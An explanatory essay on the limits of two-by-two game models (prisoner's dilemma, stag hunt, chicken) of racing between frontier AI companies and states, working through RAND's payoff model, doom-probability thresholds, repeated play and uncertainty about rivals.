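# Limits of two-by-two game models of frontier AI competition

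## The three games and what they assume about AI companies

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leading American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. These companies compete with one another, and many people who work for them think that building such systems too quickly could endanger everyone. Commentators often describe this situation as a two-by-two game, a model in which two players each choose one of two actions, giving four possible outcomes. The model comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

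For AI companies, the two actions are usually racing and restraint. Racing means building more capable models as fast as possible, while giving up some safety work. Restraint means going slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an article about several company heads' calls for slower development, Huamani and Chan (2026) note that the leading AI startups could in theory slow down at any time. Competition between them is largely what stops them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The word "unilaterally" is important because the consequences of slowing down depend on whether a company's rival slows down too. A two-by-two game represents this dependence.

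### How to read a payoff table

Company A chooses a row of the table and company B chooses a column. The cell where they meet lists A's payoff, then B's. A payoff is a number that represents how much a company values an outcome.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R, R | S, T |
| A races | T, S | P, P |

The letters are standard in game theory. T, for temptation, is a player's payoff for racing while the other holds back. R, for reward, is what each player gets when both hold back, and P, for punishment, is what each gets when both race. S, for sucker's payoff, is a player's payoff for holding back while the other races.

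Often only the order of the payoffs matters, so the tables below use ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A 4 for company A need not be worth as much as a 4 for company B. Payoffs also don't have to be profits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, can leave one another worse off. So a company that mainly wants AI to turn out well, but believes its rival would misuse a lead, may rank the four outcomes exactly as a company seeking market share does.

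### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, held separately, who must each decide whether to confess. The payoffs, from best to worst, are T, R, P and S.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

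If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for holding back and 2 for racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is A's best action whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. A company that stops racing while the other continues drops from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because a company that starts racing while the other holds back rises from 3 to 4.

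In this game, the two companies race even if they agree completely about the danger and both sincerely prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Trust doesn't help either, because A would still do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back. Restraint requires a change in the payoffs themselves, such as a penalty for racing that is large enough to bring T below R.

### The stag hunt

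In the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint, the equivalent of catching the stag, is now the best outcome, so the payoff order becomes R, T, P, S.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither action is dominant, because A does best by copying B. If B holds back, A gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing. If B races, A gets 2 from racing and 1 from restraint. The game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer mutual restraint.

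So restraint can last without any penalty for breaking it, if each company is confident enough that the other will hold back too. The confidence needed depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If the partner stays with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average, which beats 3 only when *p* is above 75 percent. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013), a paper on repeated two-by-two games, uses payoffs of 10 for the stag and 8 for the hare, which raises the threshold to 80 percent.

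A player who doesn't know what the other will do might treat both actions as equally likely. That player should hunt hare whenever T + P is greater than R + S, and game theorists then call hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the encyclopedia's example, T + P is 6 and R + S is 4, so hare hunting is risk-dominant. Two companies could each prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still race, because each sees a 70 percent chance that the other will hold back and would need a 75 percent chance to hold back itself.

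### Chicken

W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* tells the usual story of Chicken, in which teenagers in the 1950s drive straight at each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. Swerving stands for restraint, and driving on stands for racing. Mutual racing is now the worst outcome, so the order is T, R, S, P.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
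| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Again, neither company has a dominant strategy, but here A does best by doing the opposite of B. The Nash equilibria are the two outcomes in which one company races and the other holds back. Mutual restraint is unstable because either company could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing.

In chicken, each company has a good reason to yield if it believes its rival won't, and a good reason to appear unwilling to yield itself. If neither can convince the other, there is a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random with fixed probabilities. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* calculates that with payoffs of 7 for T, 6 for R, 2 for S and 0 for P, each player yields two times in three. Both therefore drive on in one case out of nine (a third times a third), even though neither has made a mistake.

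### One swap apart

The three games have almost the same payoff order, although they look like different situations. Swapping any two adjacent payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma ranking produces another well-known game.

| Game | Order, best to worst | Change from the prisoner's dilemma | Nash equilibria without random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | none | both race |
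| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | T and R swap | both hold back; both race |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | P and S swap | one races, the other holds back |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | R and P swap | both race |

In Deadlock, racing is dominant and both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The single-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fit this pattern, with 2.4 for racing alone (T), 2 for mutual racing (P), 1 for mutual restraint (R) and 0.6 for restraint alone (S). Those players have a reason to prefer mutual safety only because the risk of disaster builds up over many rounds.

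Each swap depends on what a company believes. T and R swap if the company would rather have both companies hold back than win the race alone. This can happen when winning alone risks a disaster that would also hit the winner. T falls as that risk grows, and once T drops below R, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. P and S swap if the company thinks racing alongside a rival is worse than losing to one, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken. A company may think this if it believes a second racer makes disaster much more likely.

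A tiny change in payoffs can change the game. Suppose a company values racing alone (T) at 10 and mutual restraint (R) at 9.9. Lowering T by 2 percent reverses their order and changes the game, while raising T to 1,000 leaves the order the same. Mutual restraint also requires more than one company changing its preferences. Suppose B comes to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, but A keeps the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is still dominant for A. If B knows that, B will race too, because holding back alone remains its worst outcome.

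A description in words rarely settles which game applies. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, links capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Competition between AI companies could plausibly fit any of the three. The researchers had an AI model match 604 AI risks that involve several parties to six standard games, and the average risk fitted about three of them. The instructions were deliberately generous, which raises that average. But once the scenarios spelled out how each side would view each outcome, two human readers working separately put 26 out of 30 in the same category. People can recognise these games well enough when they know the payoffs, but anyone modelling real companies has to guess them.

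### What the tables take for granted

Even with the payoffs in the right order, a two-by-two table simplifies the companies and their surroundings. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) openly state many of the simplifications in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models two countries rather than two companies. For AI companies, the simplifications are as follows.

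| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| There are two players | Several companies compete at the frontier |
| Each player is a unitary actor, an organisation with one mind and one consistent set of preferences | A company is not one decision-maker |
| The players know the payoffs | The payoffs are uncertain |
| The payoffs stay fixed | Talk of a race can change them and help to create one |
| Each player has two actions | Speed and safety are matters of degree |
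| Each player moves once, without seeing the other's choice | Companies adjust their speed over time |
| No outsider acts | Investors and governments change what restraint costs |

The objections about actions and timing often arise together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, each of two firms chooses any speed between zero and one at every moment.

The three games rely on these assumptions to different degrees. For example, a company in a prisoner's dilemma needs to know only its own payoffs, because racing is best for it whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt or a game of chicken, the best action depends on what the rival will do, so the company also has to estimate the rival's payoffs, and probably what the rival believes the company's payoffs are.

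The number of players matters most in the stag hunt. Suppose four companies compete and restraint pays off only if all four hold back. If a company thinks each of its three rivals has an independent 50 percent chance of holding back, it puts the chance that all three will at 12.5 percent. With only one rival, that chance would be 50 percent.

Timing makes the biggest difference. If B can see A's choice before making its own, the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma doesn't change, because B races whatever A does. A can predict this, so both race. In a stag hunt, moving in sequence removes the problem, because A can hold back first, knowing that B will then want to do the same. In chicken, it gives A the advantage. Once A has visibly committed to racing, B gets 2 by holding back and 1 by racing, so B holds back.

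## The case for a two-by-two game

People who build two-by-two models of AI competition usually know how much the models leave out. Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, wrote their 2025 model for policymakers. It depends on one comparison, between the benefit of being first and the risk of hurrying. They argue that a model with so few parameters gives people who disagree about AI a common starting point, and helps them separate the dangers of the technology itself from the dangers that come from incentives. Rivals can change the incentives by coordinating, even if the technology remains just as dangerous.

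A small model is also easier to criticise, because it has few assumptions to check. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. They argue that two players are enough because so few states have the computing power and talent to compete, and that two actions are enough because governments actually decide between two options. The model has four variables: one state's lead over the other, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and technological uncertainty. Without the first, it could not distinguish a leader that is far enough ahead to pause from a laggard that is tempted to skimp on safety. The researchers accept that more detail would be more realistic, but warn that it can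 make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable.

The names of the games have also become a shorthand. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Writers in Fortune (2026) called global AI competition a stag hunt too. A reader who knows the games can tell from that label that the difficult part is reassurance. People who use the label also don't have to defend exact payoffs they don't have. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables but ask readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The argument can also be made briefly in plain English. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a newsletter for people who work on policy, makes it in three short paragraphs.

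### RAND's model, step by step

The players in RAND's model are two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. These correspond to holding back and racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

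- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting the AGI that the other country built.
- x is the chance that a country that holds back still gets there first when the other accelerates. It is below 0.5.
- c is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

The cost c is a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one player's speed imposes on everyone.

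If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. Each therefore expects half of A plus half of B if both hold back, and that amount minus c if both accelerate. If only one country accelerates, it comes first with probability 1 − x, and both countries lose c. The last two columns of the table use invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.3 for x.

| What happens | Expected payoff | c = 1.5 | c = 1.7 |
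|---|---|---|---|
| The country accelerates alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Both hold back (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| The country holds back alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Accelerating against a rival that holds back raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first rather than second is worth A − B. Multiplying the two gives the gain from accelerating, before any cost of risk:

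g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With the numbers above, g is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If the rival holds back, a country that accelerates gains 1.6 and loses c. At c = 1.5, its net gain is 0.1, so T is above R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 1.7, its net loss is 0.1, so R is above T and the game is a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if g exceeds c and a stag hunt if c exceeds g.

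If the rival accelerates, the country incurs c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its decision. Accelerating still gains it 1.6, and no value of c, however large, gives it a reason to hold back alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar cancellation to reach a much bleaker result, in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect at all on the decision to race. That model assumes that the second mover faces the same chance of total loss whatever it does, whereas in RAND's model two countries that both hold back avoid c altogether. The results differ because of this one assumption about whether waiting can ever prevent the catastrophe.

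The algebra also rules out chicken. A player in chicken prefers to hold back when its rival accelerates, which requires g to be below zero, and to accelerate when its rival holds back, which requires g to be above c. If c is positive, g can't meet both conditions.

A small rise in the perceived danger could move two countries from one game to the other, making an agreement possible in principle, but still leave both unwilling to rely on it. Once c is above g, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than g divided by c. That threshold is about 94 percent at c = 1.7 and falls to 50 percent only when c reaches 3.2.

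### What would have to change

With four quantities, there are only a few ways out of the prisoner's dilemma, and anyone can calculate how much each quantity would have to change. If c is 1.5, any one of three changes is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium. Raising B from 2 to 3, perhaps by promising the loser a share of the benefits, lowers g to 1.4. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.32, so that hurrying helps slightly less, lowers g to 1.44. Or both countries could come to believe that c is above 1.6.

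A penalty for accelerating would work too. Any penalty above 0.1 brings T below R, which is enough if the countries trust each other. If they don't, the penalty has to be above 1.6, so that it outweighs all of g and makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.

The model also helps policymakers judge when verification is worthwhile. Proof that a rival is holding back gives a country reason to do the same only in the stag hunt. Inspections don't help if both sides would still rather race. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to reach a shared assessment of the risks as well as build ways to check on each other.

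### Repeating the game

One of the model's least realistic features is that each player chooses only once. Repetition can make cooperation easier, but not in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Both players will race in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If neither player knows when the game will end, and both care enough about the future, each can hold back for as long as the other does, because a player who races now would lose the other's cooperation later.

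AGI complicates this because it arrives only once. The country that gets there first wins, and the other has no later round in which to punish it for accelerating. Abraham and colleagues therefore end the game when AGI arrives, which happens with the same probability in every round. Until then, each country earns a return from ordinary AI progress that depends on both countries' pace. When AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game for the paces they chose in that round.

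Suppose first that each country must pick one pace and keep it. Let q be the chance that AGI arrives in any given round. Mutual restraint is stable if

(g − c) × q / (1 − q)

is smaller than the extra interim return per round from holding back rather than accelerating alone. At c = 1.5 and a 10 percent chance of arrival, the expression comes to about 0.01. A tiny interim advantage from holding back is then enough to sustain restraint, although the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. The reverse can happen as well. At c = 1.7 the expression is about −0.01, and a country that could earn 0.02 more per round by accelerating would do so, although the one-shot game is a stag hunt. For companies this second case seems more likely, since a better model can bring in customers long before AGI.

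RAND also examines a game in which each country can react to the other. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If interim returns are the same at every pace, RAND's condition for restraint reduces to c > qg. With g at 1.6 and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in a given round (q = 0.1), c has to exceed only 0.16, a tenth of what the one-shot game requires. The threshold is lower because a country that breaks the agreement benefits only if AGI arrives in that same round. Otherwise it starts a race that ends with both countries incurring c.

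Restraint therefore depends heavily on beliefs about when AGI will arrive. With c at 0.8, the threat restrains both countries if they think the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below 50 percent, and fails if they think it is higher. RAND holds this chance constant. If it rose over time, restraint could break down as AGI came close, and a country that expected this might accelerate earlier. The threat also depends on each country seeing when the other has accelerated.

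Root (2026), also at RAND, is less hopeful about repetition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. In both RAND models, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile.

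### A threshold for the probability of doom

RAND's c combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, separates the two. The post is a reply to people who say that nobody can stop building AI because whoever stops will lose. One of them, Hunter Ash, had argued that deterrence can't work unless a person's probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

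In the post's model, W is the value of building superintelligence first and keeping control of it. D is the loss from doom, which happens if the winner loses control. The other assumptions are as follows:

- If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0.
- The winner takes from the loser, so losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth −W.
- If both sides build, each has an equal chance of being first.
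- Only the first superintelligence matters, and the probability of doom is the same whether one side builds or both do.

A side that builds alone either gains W or loses D. If it holds back along with its rival, it gets 0. Building alone is therefore worse than mutual restraint, and the game is a stag hunt, when

probability of doom > W / (W + D)

Below that threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have both given probabilities of doom of 10 percent or more.

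The formula doesn't include the cost of losing to a rival or the odds of winning when both sides build. Fear of losing therefore can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, as the post notes, but it does make holding back harder to justify. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a probability of 12 percent, a side should hold back only if it is more than about 81 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing were twice as bad as winning is good, the side would need to be about 87 percent sure.

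The post gives too little attention to its assumption that nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. Under that assumption, restraint means not building it at all, and neither side loses anything by holding back. If restraint also meant giving up cures and economic growth, mutual restraint would be worth less than 0, and the probability of doom would have to be higher before the game became a stag hunt. In RAND's model, countries that hold back still build AGI, but more slowly. This is closer to pacing, which means slowing capability development, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

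Roussel and colleagues also assume that somebody still wins when both sides pause. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, at the lower of the two uncertainty levels they plot, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races, because a state that pauses can still win safely in this model, whereas RAND's c applies as soon as anyone accelerates. When one state has a lead, the model can also produce an outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which RAND's symmetric table cannot represent.

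### From countries to companies

RAND assumes that governments set the pace and companies follow. In the LessWrong post, the two sides can be either the United States and China or Anthropic and OpenAI. The algebra is the same whoever the players are, so companies can also compare g with c. But these quantities mean different things for a company than for a government, and their sizes may be very different.

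The difference between A and B includes military power for a country, but for a company it is largely profit and influence. A company in second place may still have a good business, which would make g smaller. The shared cost c is probably smaller too, because most of the people a company could harm neither own it nor work for it, whereas a country bears much of the damage from its own disasters. If the company counts only its own losses, its c may be far below the total damage, which pushes the game back towards a prisoner's dilemma. It's hard to say whether the change in g or the change in c has the larger effect.

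Models of profit-seeking companies have a similar dividing line. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance their technology until they stop for good, while facing a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm compares the percentage that further development would add to its future profits with the chance of disaster. Roughly, if another month adds 3 percent to future profits and carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the figures are reversed, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too. In their other 2026 model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. The firms in that model lose only their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and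 Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society.

It is harder to tell whether real companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which would make the game a stag hunt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. If anything, Amodei's concern with enforcement fits the prisoner's dilemma better, because companies in a stag hunt need assurance that their rivals will pause more than they need penalties.

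The companies' behaviour doesn't show which game they are in either, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) responds to a similar argument from readers, who point out that the companies are going fast and say they are racing. She argues that going fast still isn't clearly in the companies' selfish interest.

### RAND's own list of limitations

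Abraham and colleagues list eleven ways in which other researchers could change their assumptions.

| RAND's assumption | What might be different |
|---|---|
| Being first is worth more than being second | Latecomers may benefit from the leader's work |
| Accelerating improves the chance of being first and adds risk | Minor accidents may cause a backlash that stalls development, or speed may not add risk |
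| Both countries have the same payoffs | One may gain more from winning, or push more of the risk onto others |
| The cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do | Two accelerating countries may be more dangerous than one |
| The cost doesn't depend on the rewards | A more valuable AGI may also be more dangerous, or less |
| One payoff covers building, spreading and adopting AGI | Countries may pursue these separately, with the United States focusing on building and China on adoption |
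| AGI is certain to arrive, with the same chance in each round | The chance may grow as knowledge accumulates, or AGI may never arrive |
| Both countries choose at the same time | One may act after seeing what the other did |
| Both know the payoffs, risks and probabilities | Each may have private information |
| Both interpret the evidence in the same way | They may draw different conclusions from the same facts |
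| There are two players | Other states and private companies are competing too |

Some of these changes would favour restraint. If being second were worth more than being first, g would be negative, and holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. If accidents slowed a hasty country so much that x rose to 0.5, g would be zero and there would be nothing to gain from hurrying. Roussel and colleagues, whose list of limitations overlaps with RAND's, expect that adding players would favour racing by leaving less room for a stable pause. But they suspect a pause would be easier to sustain if neither side knew how far ahead or behind it was.

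## The objection that the payoffs are uncertain

The parameters A, B, x and c in RAND's model all describe events that haven't happened yet. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows what second place is worth or how often a hurried project ends in disaster. This uncertainty matters because plausible values can produce different games. A shared cost c of 1.5 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 1.7 gives a stag hunt, and no one can estimate c that precisely.

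Besides being uncertain about the danger, companies don't know exactly how capable their rivals are or how much those rivals want to race. They may also be confident about what a rival wants and be wrong. These problems need different remedies. For example, better safety research might narrow the estimates of c, but it wouldn't reveal what a rival plans to do.

### One assumption about danger can change the game

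In some models, one assumption about payoffs almost entirely determines which game results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI arms race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each economy's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows the growth of capability. An economy that pauses alone therefore always loses security. The paper leaves the danger from AI itself out of the security formula because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a later one. Greater danger from AI therefore couldn't turn this game into a stag hunt.

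The formula doesn't guarantee a prisoner's dilemma, because the paper assumes only that the multiplier on the rival's capability is above zero. Suppose racing brings an economy's capability to 10 and restraint brings it to 8. If each economy's payoff is its own capability minus 1.5 times its rival's, the payoffs for T, R, P and S are −2, −4, −5 and −7, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the multiplier is 0.5, they are 6, 4, 5 and 3. Both economies then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and the game is Deadlock.

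RAND's model does include danger, but it fixes the cost at c whether one player accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among their limitations without working out an alternative. Suppose instead that the shared cost is 1 if one company races and 3 if both do, perhaps because two companies under pressure from each other cut more corners. With the same values as before (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3), the payoffs become:

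| What happens | Payoff before the cost | Shared cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company races alone (T) | 7.6 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Both hold back (R) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The company holds back alone (S) | 4.4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Both race (P) | 6 | 3 | 3 |

This game is chicken, and RAND's appendix calls its conditions "generally unrealistic" because they include a country improving its chance of being first by holding back. With a fixed cost, chicken does need a condition that odd. But if a second racer adds enough danger, chicken can arise even when hurrying helps a company win and coming first is worth more than coming second.

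In general, racing is worthwhile if g, the gain from accelerating (1.6 here), is larger than the loss that racing adds. This is the loss the first racer causes if the rival is restrained, or the extra loss the second racer causes if the rival is already racing.

| | The second racer adds less than g | The second racer adds more than g |
|---|---|---|
| The first racer adds less than g | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
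| The first racer adds more than g | Stag hunt | Holding back is always better |

In RAND's model the second racer adds nothing, so only the left-hand column is possible. If both racers add the same amount, the game can't be a stag hunt or chicken. It is a prisoner's dilemma when that amount is below g, and when it is above g, each company should hold back regardless of what its rival does.

The stag hunt depends on the second racer adding less danger than the first. That could be true if the main danger comes from whichever company finishes first, but may not be if it comes from accidents, which two hurried projects would have more often than one, or from the pressure each company puts on the other. Nobody has the data to decide which of these is the main source of danger.

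The answer matters because the best choice differs between the games. In a stag hunt, a company with proof that its rival will hold back has a reason to hold back too. In the chicken game above, it has a reason to race, because it would then get 6.6 rather than 6. A company that is certain its rival will race should hold back in chicken, where it would get 3.4 rather than 3, but should race in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

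### How much trust a stag hunt needs

Even the correct name for a game leaves out a lot. In RAND's original model, a company should hold back only if the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than g/c. With g fixed at 1.6, the company needs less confidence in its rival as c rises.

| Shared cost (c) | Game | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No confidence is enough |
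| 1.7 | Stag hunt | 94% |
| 2 | Stag hunt | 80% |
| 3.2 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 8 | Stag hunt | 20% |

A company that is 75 percent sure its rival will hold back has no reason to stop racing until c is above about 2.1. A rise in c from 1.7 to 8 would therefore matter far more than a rise from 1.5 to 1.7, although only the smaller rise changes which named game the payoffs form.

Arguments over whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt therefore matter less than they seem to. Close to the boundary between the two games, companies would behave in nearly the same way in either one. Further into the stag hunt region, it's more useful to ask how far c exceeds g and how much the companies trust each other.

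### A small chance of facing a committed racer

A company may know its own payoffs but not its rival's. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that a tiny doubt about a rival's preferences can be enough to prevent restraint. In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A player that holds back while the other builds suffers a large loss. Building has a financial or psychological cost, and building alone also brings a small gain. Each player knows only its own cost.

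Nearly all players in this model have the payoffs of a stag hunt. The exceptions are committed racers, whose cost of building is lower than the small gain from building alone. They build regardless of what the other player does.

Suppose that the loss from being caught without weapons is 10, the gain from building alone is 0.05, and a player's cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. Then the 1 percent of players whose cost is below 0.05 are committed racers, who build whatever the other player does. For everyone else, a 1 percent chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 0.1 from not building. Together with the possible gain from building alone, this is enough to make players with a cost below about 0.15 build too. The share who build is now 3 percent, which gives players with slightly higher costs a reason to build, and the share rises to 7, 15, 31, 62 and then 100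 percent. In the only equilibrium, every player builds, although 99 percent of them would prefer that nobody did.

A few committed racers aren't enough to make everyone race. Baliga and Sjöström's result also requires enough players at every level of cost for the fear of others racing to spread from one level to the next. If 1 percent of players were committed racers and the rest had costs between 4 and 5, nobody else would join the race, because none of them would accept a cost of at least 4 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 10. The danger is therefore greatest when companies could plausibly have almost any attitude to racing, and much smaller when everyone knows that nearly all of them strongly dislike it.

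The chain can also stop if one player's preferences become public. In the example, if everyone knew that one player's cost was above about 0.15, that player could hold back, and so could any rival that wasn't a committed racer. A company that convincingly showed how much it disliked racing might therefore make restraint possible for both itself and its rival.

Talk can also help, even when messages don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action. This is surprising because every player wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which players send a "dove" or "hawk" message before they choose, and these messages still carry information.

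| Type of player | Message | What the player does next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (high cost of building) | Dove | Holds back if the other also sends "dove" |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | Holds back if the other also sends "hawk" |
| Very tough, including committed racers | Dove | Builds if the other also sends "dove" |

If the messages differ, both players build. The fairly tough players are willing to send "hawk" because they then learn for certain what the other side will do. Because they don't send "dove", the players who do are either very tough, which is rare, or normal, and fear can't spread across the gap between the two groups. If committed racers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

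In this equilibrium, both the most and the least aggressive players can send a peaceful message. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he didn't intend to keep. Normal players accept this risk only because very tough players are rare. In a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone knows that both sides would rather race, the same messages would have no effect.

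### Knowing how capable a rival is

Information about rivals' capabilities can make a race between companies more dangerous, although information about their intentions may make them safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state chooses how much of its research capability to give up for safety, and the rest determines its performance in the race. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states equally.

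The better performer doesn't always win. How often it wins depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead in performance))

With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time when decisiveness, *m*, is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 99 percent when it is 50. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then improves a state's chances much more.

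In a model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, if neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety. The outcome is always at least as safe as when each state knows only its own capability. In that case, stronger states can be more cautious, while weaker ones take more risks to make up for their weakness.

If both capabilities are public, states compete less when they are far apart and cut safety sharply when they are close together. In the limit where the better performer always wins, and with enmity at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a leader ahead by 0.9 or more takes no risk. A leader ahead by 0.45 accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster, and one ahead by 0.09 accepts a 90 percent chance. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

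They illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| | The laggard is close behind | The laggard is far behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities are private** | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities are public** | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

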